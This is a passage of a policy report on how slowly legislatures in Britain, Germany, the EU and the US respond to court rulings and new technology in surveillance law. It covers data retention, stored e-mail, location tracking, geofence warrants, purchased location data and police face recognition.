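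The MPs had proposed 1 January. The High Court, in *Davis & Ors v SSHD*, thought that too soon because "legislation enacted in haste is more prone to error". If Parliament decided that an independent body should approve requests, the government would also need time to set one up.

### From Snowden to the act of 2016

The 2014 act was set to expire on 31 December 2016 and required David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to review investigatory powers. May (2015), in *Review calls for overhaul of surveillance laws*, traces the review to the Snowden disclosures and a dispute within the coalition government over access to communications data.

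Anderson wrote in his June 2015 report that RIPA had been patched until it was "incomprehensible to all but a tiny band of initiates", a passage quoted by the campaign group Privacy International. The report runs to 373 pages and makes 124 recommendations, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Anderson recommended that the agencies keep their powers to collect data in bulk, but that judicial commissioners rather than ministers approve warrants. The prime minister's office hinted that it would reject that change, according to the Benton Institute's *UK intelligence agencies should keep mass surveillance powers, report says*.

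The Investigatory Powers Act, which became law on 29 November 2016, was a compromise. For the most intrusive powers, a minister decides whether to issue a warrant and a judicial commissioner must then approve it. The act also openly authorises bulk interception, bulk hacking, the bulk collection of call records and the use of large personal datasets. Some of this had been secret until 2015. That November, the government disclosed that MI5, the domestic security service, had been collecting British call records in bulk since 2005 under a vaguely worded 1984 law.

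For that programme, the total lag to the 2016 act was about eleven years. The trigger lag from Snowden was almost three and a half years, compared with two years for the USA FREEDOM Act. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of domestic telephone records, while Parliament authorised bulk collection with closer supervision. The 2016 act restrained the government more than RIPA had, because a minister could no longer approve these warrants alone. But it also legalised practices whose legal basis the public had been unable to assess.

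The government appealed, and the High Court's deadline of 31 March 2016 passed without a new statute. Parliament's own sunset date seems to have mattered more, since the new act came a month before it.

Even then, Part 4 of the 2016 act largely repeated the retention rules of 2014. In December 2016 the EU court ruled in Watson's case and a Swedish one that EU law did not allow the indiscriminate retention of everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. After the campaign group Liberty brought a new challenge, the home secretary conceded that Part 4 was incompatible with EU law, as Monckton Chambers' *Investigatory Powers Act not ‘general and indiscriminate’, says Divisional Court* (2018) reports.

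The concession covered the same two failings that the High Court had found in 2015. In April 2018 the judges gave the government until 1 November to correct them, according to the High Court's *Summary of the Judgment* (2018). The Home Office had asked for until April 2019, Hearty reports in *High Court backs Investigatory Powers Act but amendment deadline shortened* (2018). Ministers signed *The Data Retention and Acquisition Regulations 2018* (2018) on 31 October, one day before the deadline and more than four and a half years after the EU court's original ruling.

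Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act in April 2024 after reviews by the Home Office and Anderson in 2023, without a court ruling prompting the change. The act relaxed the safeguards for datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies wanted to train machine-learning systems on them. It also lets ministers require communications companies to warn them before making technical changes that would reduce the government's access. The act mainly expanded the agencies' powers, although judicial commissioners gained a role in supervising the new datasets.

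### Germany's constitutional court

German police and intelligence officers began to consider searching computers remotely by secretly installing software on them. In January 2007 the Federal Court of Justice, which hears criminal appeals, ruled that the ordinary search rules did not allow police to do this, because those rules covered only searches that the suspect knew about. Intelligence officers had already been using the method under an internal instruction from 2005.

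The state of North Rhine-Westphalia passed a law allowing its domestic intelligence agency to search computers secretly. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down that power on 27 February 2008. The court found a gap in existing rights, because the secrecy of telecommunications protected only messages in transit and the privacy of the home did not cover a laptop used elsewhere. It therefore recognised a new constitutional right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems.

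The right is not absolute, and the court said officials could secretly search a computer if facts pointed to a concrete danger to someone's life or freedom, or to the foundations of the state. A judge normally had to approve the search first, and the law had to protect the most intimate parts of private life.

Like *Berger* and *Katz* in the United States, the ruling restricted a practice but set out how the legislature could authorise it. The federal interior ministry already wanted this power for the Federal Criminal Police, the national investigative force. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, initially rejected the bill. A compromise removed a clause that would have let police begin urgent searches without a judge's approval, and the law was promulgated on 25 December 2008, ten months after the ruling.

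In April 2016 Germany's constitutional court found parts of the federal police law too broad and gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct them. Parliament replaced the law in 2017, a year early.

The court used the same method for foreign intelligence. A 2016 law, passed after the Snowden disclosures, had given the Federal Intelligence Service an explicit power to intercept from within Germany the communications of foreigners abroad. Its drafters assumed that the constitution's protection of telecommunications did not extend to those foreigners. Journalists and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders challenged the law.

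On 19 May 2020 the court ruled that the German state must respect fundamental rights abroad. It required tighter limits on the purpose and volume of collection, protection for journalists' and lawyers' confidential contacts, and independent oversight with powers like a court's. It let the old provisions stay in force until 31 December 2021.

The Bundestag passed the replacement in March 2021, and it took effect in January 2022. An independent council that includes six senior judges now checks whether important surveillance measures are lawful before they begin. But the law also expressly allowed the service to hack foreign computer systems, and it limits bulk collection to 30 percent of the capacity of the world's telecommunications networks, a loose limit for one agency.

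### What a court's deadline changes

| Ruling | Response | Trigger lag | Court's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Malone*, 1984 | Act of 1985 | Just under 1 year | None |
| *Halford*, 1997 | Act of 2000 | 3 years 1 month | None |
| German computer searches, 2008 | Federal police law | 10 months | None |
| EU data retention, 2014 | British emergency act | 100 days | None |
| *Davis and Watson*, 2015 | Act of 2016 | 1 year 4 months | 31 March 2016 |
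| German federal police law, 2016 | Law of 2017 | 1 year 1 month | 30 June 2018 |
| *Liberty*, 2018 | Regulations | 6 months | 1 November 2018 |
| German foreign intelligence, 2020 | Law of 2021 | 11 months | 31 December 2021 |

The law seems to have changed faster when the government would lose something by waiting. Deadlines seem to be a weaker predictor, since the cases that had them were not consistently faster. The EU ruling of 2014 threatened records that British police used every day, and Parliament replaced the rules in 100 days. *Halford* concerned a gap in the law that hardly hindered the agencies, and little changed until the Human Rights Act was about to take effect.

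A deadline makes it harder to leave a ruling unanswered. The three governments that did not appeal against the dates in the table all met them, though the British regulations of 2018 had only a day to spare. But unlawful surveillance may continue until the deadline. Germany's foreign intelligence service could keep using provisions for 19 months after the German court found them unconstitutional. The court has continued to set such deadlines, including in its 2023 ruling on automated data analysis.

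### Data retention without a common EU rule

The EU never replaced the directive its court annulled in 2014. National retention laws did not lapse automatically, so each country had to choose whether to defend, amend or abandon its own. Germany's constitutional court had already struck down the German version in 2010. The German parliament passed a narrower one in 2015, but the telecommunications regulator suspended enforcement in 2017, days before companies had to comply. The EU court ruled against that law in 2022.

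The difficulty is partly substantive. Police value retained records because they can look up a suspect's past contacts after a crime, and nobody knows beforehand whose records will matter. A murder victim's last caller, for example, may have been unknown to them. A law that covers only known suspects or selected districts will probably miss that caller, but one that covers everybody faces the objection the court raised in 2014.

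The court has since allowed some exceptions. In October 2020 it accepted general retention for a limited period when a country faces a serious threat to national security, and the retention of internet addresses to fight serious crime. In April 2024 it also allowed governments to use retained internet addresses to identify people suspected of lesser offences, if companies store the addresses separately from other data that could reveal someone's private life.

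These exceptions gave the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, more options for a new data retention law. In June 2025 it published a plan for police access to data that included an assessment of new retention rules. It consulted the public that summer, more than eleven years after the annulment, and was still deciding what a common law should contain.

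## E-mail, location and purchased data in the United States, 2010 to 2026

American courts can hold a search unconstitutional, but unlike Germany's constitutional court, they do not normally give the legislature a deadline for new rules. Between 2010 and 2026, federal judges restricted police access to stored e-mail, the movements of cars and the locations of phones. Congress passed no statute in response to any of those rulings. But it amended the 1986 communications act in 2018, less than two years after a ruling denied the Justice Department access to evidence stored abroad.

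### *Warshak* and stored e-mail

Steven Warshak ran an Ohio company that sold Enzyte, a "male enhancement" pill. In 2005 federal agents investigating him for fraud got about 27,000 of his e-mails from his internet provider, first with a subpoena and then with a court order that required less than probable cause. Warshak found out more than a year later. The agents had relied on the 1986 act, which gives stored messages less protection after 180 days.

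In December 2010, in *United States v. Warshak*, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states held that customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the content of e-mail held by a commercial provider. The government therefore needs a warrant to obtain it, however old the messages are. The judges distinguished *Miller*, the 1976 ruling on bank records, because a bank uses its customers' cheques in its own business, whereas an e-mail provider carries and keeps messages meant for someone else, much as the post office does. Congress had modelled the stored-data rules of 1986 on the law of bank records, so this reasoning removed much of their justification.

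Warshak's e-mails stayed in evidence because the agents had relied on the act in good faith, and the ruling bound courts in only four states. But *ECPA is Older than Top Gun* (2017), an article by the law firm ZwillGen, reports that internet providers commonly cited the ruling when they refused to hand over content without a warrant. A detective who read only the statute would think a subpoena was enough for a seven-month-old message, but the provider would often require a warrant.

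### The Email Privacy Act

In March 2010, nine months before *Warshak*, Google, Microsoft, AT&T and other companies formed a coalition with civil liberties groups to ask Congress for the same rule. According to Brookings, members have introduced bills to update the 1986 act in every Congress since.

The Email Privacy Act came closest to becoming law, passing the House by 419 votes to 0 in April 2016. It would have required a warrant for all stored content, with exceptions for emergencies, congressional subpoenas and advertisements that anyone could read. Some orders forbidding a provider to tell a customer about a search had no end date. The bill would have limited each order to 180 days unless the government applied for an extension.

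Senators Patrick Leahy and Mike Lee took nearly the same text to the Senate Judiciary Committee in May, where EFF (2016) expected up to eight amendments. Senator John Cornyn of Texas offered the most damaging amendment. It would have let the FBI obtain the times, senders and recipients of e-mails with national security letters, which are demands for records that the FBI issues without a judge's approval (Fortune, *Push to Expand FBI Surveillance Power Threatens Email Privacy Bill*, 2016).

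Some officials said the change corrected a "typo" in the law, but the bill's supporters considered it a new power. On 6 June, companies, trade associations and civil society groups told senators they would oppose any version of the bill that included the change, in a letter the Institute for Policy Innovation published as *Coalition Letter Opposing National Security Letter Amendment to Email Privacy Act* (2016). FCW's *Email privacy update stalls in Senate* (2016) reported that Cornyn would not withdraw the amendment, and Lee took the bill off the committee's agenda on 9 June.

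MIT Technology Review's *Why Congress Can’t Seem to Fix This 30-Year-Old Law* reports that Jeff Sessions of Alabama led the opposition on the committee. The bill let providers choose whether to hand over messages in an emergency, and Sessions wanted to require them to do so. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, cannot seek a criminal warrant, so it wanted another way to get e-mail from providers in civil cases. That was a real gap, but the commission told Congress in 2015 that it had not used a subpoena to get e-mail content from a provider since *Warshak*.

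On 22 June the full Senate voted on a similar FBI power as an amendment to a spending bill. The amendment received 58 votes in favour and 38 against, two short of the 60 it needed. New America's *OTI Applauds Senate Vote to Reject FBI Surveillance Expansion* (2016) welcomed the result as a rejection, although most of the senators voting had supported the amendment. If Cornyn had got his amendment into the e-mail bill in committee, Lee and Leahy would probably have lacked the votes to remove it on the floor.

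The House passed the bill again in February 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. *Warshak* may have made the failure easier to accept. Large providers already demanded warrants, so most of their customers had the bill's protection in practice, and investigators had adapted. A senator could block the bill, and perhaps win something in exchange, while taking little away from anyone. The 180-day rule is still in the statute almost sixteen years after the ruling.

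### Microsoft's servers in Ireland

A second dispute over the 1986 act concerned e-mail stored abroad. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the e-mail of a suspected drug trafficker. Microsoft, which stored the messages in Dublin, refused to hand them over. In July 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for the company, holding that a warrant under the act did not reach data outside the United States.

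After the ruling, American investigators could lose access to a suspect's e-mail because of where a company stored it. A judge in another part of the country disagreed with the ruling in early 2017, so providers faced different rules in different courts. The 1986 act also barred providers from giving stored content directly to foreign police, who had to apply through the American government and wait. MIT Technology Review reported that some countries had responded by requiring companies to keep copies of data locally, and that Britain and Brazil claimed the power to demand content stored abroad.

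Congress passed the CLOUD Act as part of a large spending bill in March 2018, 20 months after Microsoft's victory. The act requires providers to produce data they control, wherever they store it. It also lets the government make agreements under which approved countries can send requests directly to American companies. The Supreme Court had heard the Microsoft case a few weeks before the act passed, and dismissed it because the new law had settled the question.

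Several civil liberties groups opposed the act because it let foreign police get messages under their own country's rules, without an American judge's approval. These groups had helped to bring about the 419 to 0 vote in 2016, but this time the large technology companies and the Justice Department supported the act they opposed. Jennifer Daskal, a law professor whose work Brookings summarises, argues that critics have misread the act as a broad new surveillance power, since it left the standards for obtaining data unchanged. The act did not change what investigators must prove, but it restored their access to data that the Microsoft ruling had put out of reach. By April 2026 the government had made only two of the agreements with other countries.

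Technology companies supported both bills, so their backing cannot explain why only the CLOUD Act passed. The reason seems to be that the Justice Department needed it and could manage without the Email Privacy Act. MIT Technology Review noted in 2017 that Congress could consider reforms to the 1986 act one by one or as a package. Congress made the change the department needed separately from the other reforms, amending the part of the 1986 act that contains the 180-day rule but leaving that rule unchanged.

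### Following cars and phones

The Supreme Court heard several cases on location tracking while Congress debated e-mail. It had already ruled on a device that gathers information from a distance in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). In 1992 federal agents had pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon and detected heat from the lamps he used to grow marijuana. The Court held that this was a search, although the imager showed only warm patches on the outside of the house.

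In 2005 agents attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep used by Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner they suspected of dealing cocaine, and followed it for 28 days. They had a warrant but installed the tracker a day after it expired, and in Maryland instead of Washington. In 2012 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the agents had carried out a search. Five reached that conclusion because the agents had physically attached the device to the car. An overlapping group of five thought that long-term monitoring invaded Jones's privacy even without physical attachment. The Court did not decide whether tracking a car always requires a warrant, or how the law applied to a phone that reports its own location.

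Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill in 2011 to require warrants for location tracking, but neither chamber passed it. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling protected the data on the phone but did not settle who could get the records phone companies kept.

*Carpenter v. United States* concerned cell-tower location records. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack and mobile phone shops had obtained Timothy Carpenter's records through orders under the 1986 act, which required less than probable cause. The records gave an average of 101 locations a day, each accurate only to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that getting seven days of these records was a search, and that police generally needed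 a warrant.

In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether police need a warrant for less than a week of tower records. It also did not rule on tracking a phone in real time, or on "tower dumps", in which a company lists every phone that connected to a given tower. Brookings describes lower courts as divided on such methods. The text of the 1986 act still allows police to get a week of tower records without a warrant, although *Carpenter* forbids it.

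These four cases took from almost five to more than nine years to go from search to ruling. Michael Dreeben, who argued all four for the government, told Brookings that the country should not rely on the Fourth Amendment and the Supreme Court alone. Besides the delay, he pointed out that a ruling on one set of facts seldom resolves all the questions that police and companies have.

### A robbery in Midlothian, Virginia

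*Chatrie v. United States* illustrates both problems. On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian of $195,000. Security footage suggested that he had been talking on a phone as he approached, but police could not identify him. They got a warrant requiring Google to search its Location History database for phones within 150 metres of the building. The search had three steps:

| Step | What Google gave the police | Users |
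|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations inside the circle over one hour, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Locations anywhere over two hours, without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery. The other 18 people had done nothing to attract suspicion except be nearby. The second step showed some users' trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

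Google had worked out these steps with law enforcement officials when the warrants began to multiply, and no statute prescribed them. Justice Jackson noted in a separate opinion that the officers first asked for the wider data and the account details of all 19 people, and shortened the list only because Google insisted. Without rules from Congress, Google's employees were deciding how many bystanders the police could investigate.

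On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the police had carried out a search when they obtained two hours of location data. The government had argued that such short periods should be exempt because they reveal too little about a person's life. Justice Kagan replied that even a short period can show who went to a political rally or a defence lawyer's office. She also asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request the morning's locations and then, half an hour later, the afternoon's.

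Justice Gorsuch supplied the sixth vote for a different reason. He considered the location record Chatrie's property, like a diary left in someone else's care. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought that Chatrie had voluntarily given the information to Google and that the period it covered was too short to matter.

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid at any of its three steps. NC Criminal Law says it is still unclear whether anyone can draft a valid geofence warrant, or whether police can ask Google who searched for a particular phrase. Chatrie will almost certainly gain nothing from the ruling, because the officers relied on a warrant that a magistrate had approved.

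Alito called the technique "now-obsolete" because Google had by then stopped keeping the data on its own servers. His view has some support, since Google was also the only company known to have responded to geofence warrants. But Apple, Uber and Snapchat had also received them, and any company that keeps its customers' locations could receive one.

A statute could settle what the Court left open. One of the 2026 proposals that Brookings describes, by the law professor Paul Ohm, would ban searches for unknown people in company databases unless Congress had specifically allowed that type of search. Police could get a geofence warrant only for a serious crime and after showing that they needed it. A judge would supervise each step, and the law would limit how many people the police could identify.

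### Cell-site simulators

Police can also locate phones without asking a company. A cell-site simulator, often called a Stingray after one model, imitates a mobile phone tower. Phones look for the strongest signal, so those nearby connect to the device and transmit their identifying numbers. If officers know a suspect's number, they can drive around with the device and follow the signal to a building. If they don't, they can use it at several places the suspect visits and look for the number that keeps appearing. In both cases, the simulator also collects the numbers of all other phones in range.

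FBI technicians used a cell-site simulator in 1995 to help find the fugitive hacker Kevin Mitnick. The technology became widely known only in 2011, after a defendant in Arizona named Daniel Rigmaiden pieced together from court papers how agents had found him. The FBI required local police departments to sign agreements not to disclose the devices, and prosecutors sometimes had to drop a case to keep them secret. In April 2015 a Baltimore detective testified that his department had used simulators about 4,300 times since 2007.

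Cell-site simulators imitate cell towers to identify and locate nearby phones. Federal agents had generally used them under pen register orders, which do not require probable cause. On 3 September 2015 the Justice Department adopted a policy requiring its agents to get a warrant, except in emergencies and other exceptional circumstances. Agents looking for a known phone must delete the data as soon as they find the phone, and at least once a day. The policy does not bind state and local police unless they are working with the department's agents, and a later attorney general could withdraw it.

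Washington State passed a law requiring a warrant for cell-site simulators in May 2015, and California followed in October. Except with consent or in an emergency, California police also need a warrant to get e-mail of any age, location records or the contents of a phone. A companion law requires most local agencies to get approval at a public meeting before they acquire a simulator. California resolved in one year several questions that Congress had failed to resolve since 2010.

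California legislated on cell-site simulators about four years after they were publicized in 2011. Congress still has not passed a law specifically on the devices. In 2021 members introduced a bill to require warrants, but it did not reach a vote. Part of the reason may be that police can use a simulator without going through a company. When the rules on e-mail were unclear, providers could refuse requests, challenge them in court and lobby for a statute. Police who use a simulator don't send anyone a request, and most people whose phones connect to one never learn of it.

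### Buying location records

A government agency can avoid a warrant for location data by buying the data. Many phone apps record their users' locations and pass them to advertising companies, which sell them to data brokers. A broker's customers can outline a building on a map and see which devices were inside it on a given day. The records usually list an advertising number instead of a name, but a device that is at the same address every night is easy to match to the person who lives there.

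The legal argument for these purchases is that a broker sells willingly, to the government as to anyone else, whereas *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned demands backed by a court. The 1986 act also offers little protection. It bars telephone and e-mail companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it lets them share records other than the content of messages with private parties, and it doesn't cover most brokers and apps. A company can therefore pass information to a broker, which can sell it to an agency that would have needed a court order to get it from the company.

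*Chatrie* may have weakened the argument for letting agencies buy data. The majority wrote that using a phone in the ordinary way does not forfeit a person's privacy or leave companies free to hand that person's data to the government. That reasoning would seem to apply equally to data an agency pays for, but the case did not involve a purchase, and the holding concerns information that police demand.

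Immigration agencies were buying phone location data by 2018, and the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the practice in February 2020. Federal agencies had been buying other personal records since at least 2001, so counting those purchases would make the lag longer. In March 2026, eight years after *Carpenter*, the FBI told the Senate that it was still buying location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

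The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would require an agency to get a court order to buy records if it would need one to obtain the same records directly. Senators from both parties introduced it in April 2021. The House passed it on 17 April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

The White House opposed the bill in 2024, arguing that a purchase ban would affect only American agencies, because foreign governments and private companies could still buy the data. This is a good reason to regulate the brokers as well, but a weaker reason to exempt the police, who unlike advertisers can use a person's movements to arrest them. The bill had a harder time than the Email Privacy Act because it would end something that agencies do regularly. The earlier bill mostly confirmed existing practice, since many providers already insisted on warrants for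 e-mail.

The public still knows little about how much data federal agencies buy. In September 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on the intelligence agencies' purchases, which gives figures on the sensitive data they buy and some of their spending. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) notes that federal law enforcement provides no equivalent and calls on Congress to require one.

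### Congress since *Chatrie*

By early December 2026, five months after *Chatrie*, Congress had passed no statute on stored e-mail, phone location or purchased data. The lags so far are:

| Practice | Counted from | Lag so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-site simulators | FBI use, 1995 | About 31 years |
| Old e-mail without a warrant | *Warshak*, December 2010 | Almost 16 years |
| Geofence warrants | Google's first, 2016 | About 10 years |
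| Purchased phone locations | Immigration agencies' purchases, 2018 | About 8 years |

The e-mail figure is a trigger lag, since the 1986 act already covered the practice. The others are total lags.

At least two bills in Congress would limit government purchases of data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act is now Title II of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026). In the spring, Wyden's bill was in the Senate Judiciary Committee with no vote scheduled, according to ModernAction's bill-tracking page, *Officially: Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*. ModernAction also listed a rival bill, the SAFE Act, which has its own limits on buying data and had reached the Senate's calendar.

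Brookings describes six proposals by lawyers and academics for amending the 1986 act, with draft legislation. One is Ohm's plan for geofence warrants. Others would require a warrant for all stored content and create a separate chapter of law for phone location. The location chapter, by Jim Dempsey, would cover tower dumps, cell-site simulators and purchases of location data, so police could not avoid the rule by changing their method. Under a proposal by David Kris, a former Justice Department official, a customer could name a trusted person in advance. If a judge barred the provider from telling the customer about a search, the provider could tell that person instead, with the court's approval.

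Aaron Cooper proposes giving intercepted e-mail the same protection as intercepted telephone calls, and letting courts exclude from evidence any messages the government obtained unlawfully from a provider. Daskal proposes that investigators who want a company's data ask the company before asking its cloud provider, unless they suspect the company itself.

Brookings also suggests restoring the technical advice that Congress lost in 1995, when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. Better advice would help with cell-site simulators and broker data. The e-mail bill would probably have failed anyway, because 419 members of the House already understood the problem well enough to vote for a solution.

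If any of these changes pass, it will most likely be as part of the renewal of Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' communications through American companies. Both Senate bills would extend it. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the collection continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a community news digest, explains that the foreign intelligence court had approved a one-year certification in March, and that companies must keep supplying data until the certification expires.

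In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* an effort to add the renewal to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform the programme, took over. Senators had to choose between reform and losing the power when section 215 expired in 2015, but this time they can put off that choice until the certification expires in March 2027.

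## Face recognition, 2001 to 2026

Licence offices and police stations have kept photographs for generations, but police needed a name to look one up. An officer who had only a picture could do little except show it to people. Face recognition lets police start with the picture and get a name. It was the first widely deployed form of AI to change what police could learn from images they already held, so laws about collecting information did little to restrain it.

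### How the pictures became searchable

Face recognition software finds a face in an image and converts it into a list of numbers, called a template. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar templates. To search a database, the software compares one template with all the others and returns the closest ones that pass a threshold, which the operator can adjust. A stricter threshold returns fewer wrong people but misses the right person more often.

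The average number of false matches also rises in proportion to the size of the database. If the chance of falsely matching any one stranger is one in a million, a search of 7.5 million strangers' photographs would return seven or eight false matches on average, even if the suspect was not in the database.

In January 2001, cameras with face recognition software scanned the crowd entering the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida. According to VICE's *That time the Super Bowl secretly used facial recognition software on fans*, police said the software had helped to identify 19 people with outstanding warrants, but the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *This week in privacy history* (2010) calls the experiment a failure that identified no criminals. That summer Tampa accepted a free one-year trial and connected the software to 36 cameras in its nightlife district. The Christian Science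 Monitor's *Smile, you're on police camera* described Tampa as the first US city to scan every passer-by. The street system didn't work, and the city gave it up in 2003.

Tampa's police had more success with posed pictures. IAPP reports that by 2010 they were photographing drivers at traffic stops and comparing the pictures with 7.5 million mug shots, and that the programme had led to more than 500 arrests.

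Early systems relied largely on measurements that engineers designed by hand. From about 2014, developers instead trained neural networks on very large collections of labelled faces. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests the software, found that the best program missed the matching photograph in 4 percent of searches in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018. Those tests used fairly good portraits, so a still from a shop's security camera would usually give worse results.

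The arrival of face recognition is hard to date because the technology improved gradually. American police were using it in 2001, but the software took years to become reliable enough for routine searches of millions of pictures. A driver's licence photograph taken in 2008 was far easier to search in 2018, even though nobody had collected any new information about the driver.

### What the public learned, and when

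Newspapers reported on Tampa's cameras within days, so secrecy does not explain the early delay. People knew much less about the databases. Before 2016, the evidence on police use was mostly anecdotal, according to *Perpetual Line-Up*, HKS Spotlight's case study of the investigation that changed this.

Georgetown Law's *Half of All American Adults are in a Police Face Recognition Database* (October 2016) reported that police could search the faces of more than 117 million adults, and that one in four law enforcement agencies had access to such a system. Many of the people in the databases had never been arrested but were included because 26 states let police search driving licence photographs. The study, which drew on more than 100 freedom of information requests to police and other agencies, found almost no regulation.

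*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, so the study did not directly measure the risk of a false match. NIST measured that risk in 2019 and found that many programs falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The gap varied a great deal between programs and was much smaller in the most accurate ones.

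The *New York Times* reported in January 2020 that Clearview AI had copied about three billion pictures from social media and other websites, and that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its search tool. An officer could now identify a suspect who was not in a government database, for example from a holiday photograph posted by a friend.

In June 2020 the New York Times reported the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb. Software had matched his old licence photograph to a poor image of a man stealing watches, and police held him for about 30 hours. It was the first publicly known wrongful arrest based on face recognition, although at least two earlier ones came to light afterwards.

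### San Francisco and the cities that followed

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 in May 2019 to ban face recognition by city departments, including the police. The proposal had been before the board for less than four months. The city's police said they weren't using the technology at the time, so the ban changed little for them. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans that summer, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, did so in 2020. Portland also prohibited private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public.

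New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, as violent crime rose, the city council decided to let police use it to look for suspects in such crimes.

### State laws and reversals

Washington State passed a detailed law on face recognition in March 2020, and it took effect in July 2021. The bill's sponsor worked for Microsoft, which supported it, while the American Civil Liberties Union wanted a moratorium. Agencies must publish a report before they use the technology, and a person must review decisions that have serious consequences. Police generally need a warrant for live identification or for tracking someone over time, and a match alone cannot establish probable cause.

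Maine's 2021 law is stricter. It bans most government use of face recognition, but police investigating a serious crime can ask the FBI or the state's licence bureau to run a search if they have probable cause to believe the unidentified person committed it. Police therefore don't operate the software themselves, and the agency that does can keep a record of their requests.

Virginia prohibited local police from using face recognition without express permission from the legislature, starting in July 2021. Exactly a year later, a new law gave them that permission for a list of purposes, provided the software had scored at least 98 percent in NIST's tests for all demographic groups. This was a reversal, but the ban had also worked as written, since police had needed the legislature's approval and the legislature attached conditions to it.

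In 2019 California passed a three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras, and legislators let it expire at the start of 2023. Unlike the expiry date on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which ended a surveillance power unless Congress renewed it, this one gave a power back to the police when legislators did nothing.

By the end of 2024, 15 states had laws limiting police use of face recognition. Maryland was among the later states, enacting its law in 2024, although a legislator there had proposed rules after Georgetown Law published *The Perpetual Line-Up* in 2016.

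### No federal statute

Congress still has not passed a general law on police face recognition. In June 2020, the day after the story about Williams appeared, Democrats introduced a bill to stop federal use, and they reintroduced it on 25 September 2026. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the bill would prohibit federal agencies from using biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their bodies, unless Congress explicitly authorised the system. According to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026), it would also withhold some federal grants from states that did not pass matching bans. All five named sponsors are Democrats, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

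Federal agencies are using face recognition in the street. During an immigration campaign in Minnesota in early 2026, agents scanned people's faces with Mobile Fortify, a smartphone app that searches several government databases. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, call the app integral to the operation. Minneapolis banned face recognition by its own police and other departments in 2021, but a city's ban does not bind federal agents.

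Immigration and Customs Enforcement planned to give a face-scanning app to more than 1,200 local police departments, according to Raw Story's *'Recipe for disaster'* (2026), which relies on an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media. Local officers would get the app without a vote by their councils or legislatures.

Mills reports that the American Civil Liberties Union filed two more wrongful-arrest lawsuits in 2026, one in Florida and one in Maryland. Maryland had a face recognition law by then, but Florida had no comparable law.

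### Did American police follow the rules?

The evidence is patchy, and most of it comes from journalists who obtained police records. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches for them since the ban, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman acknowledged that the requests broke the city's rules, but the department faced no penalty. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, officers received the results of at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force.

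The numbers are small for two large police departments over several years, which suggests the bans greatly reduced searches. But they are minimums, since a call or text to a colleague in the next county may leave no record a journalist could find.

The breach in New Orleans was more serious. The city's 2022 rules allowed searches for particular suspects in violent crimes. In May 2025, the *Post* reported that for about two years a private network of more than 200 cameras had sent police live alerts whenever it detected someone on a watchlist. The police chief had paused the alerts in April. The council had required reports on face recognition, but the reports did not include these alerts.

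Police departments' internal policies have also been weak. In January 2025 the *Post* found that officers in 15 departments had arrested people after a software match with no other evidence linking them to the crime, although many departments told officers to treat a match only as a lead. Detroit has a firmer rule under the June 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit. Police there may not arrest someone based solely on a face search, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one, and a court can enforce the agreement for four years.

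The line-up rule addresses cases where software picks the stranger who looks most like the suspect and police then show his picture to a witness. The witness may choose him because of the same resemblance, so the second identification adds little to the first.

### The European Union's AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a general law on AI that would ban police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to remove the exceptions, but national governments wanted to keep them, and negotiators restored most of them that December.

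| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act |
| 13 June 2024 | The Parliament and the Council sign it |
| 1 August 2024 | It enters into force |
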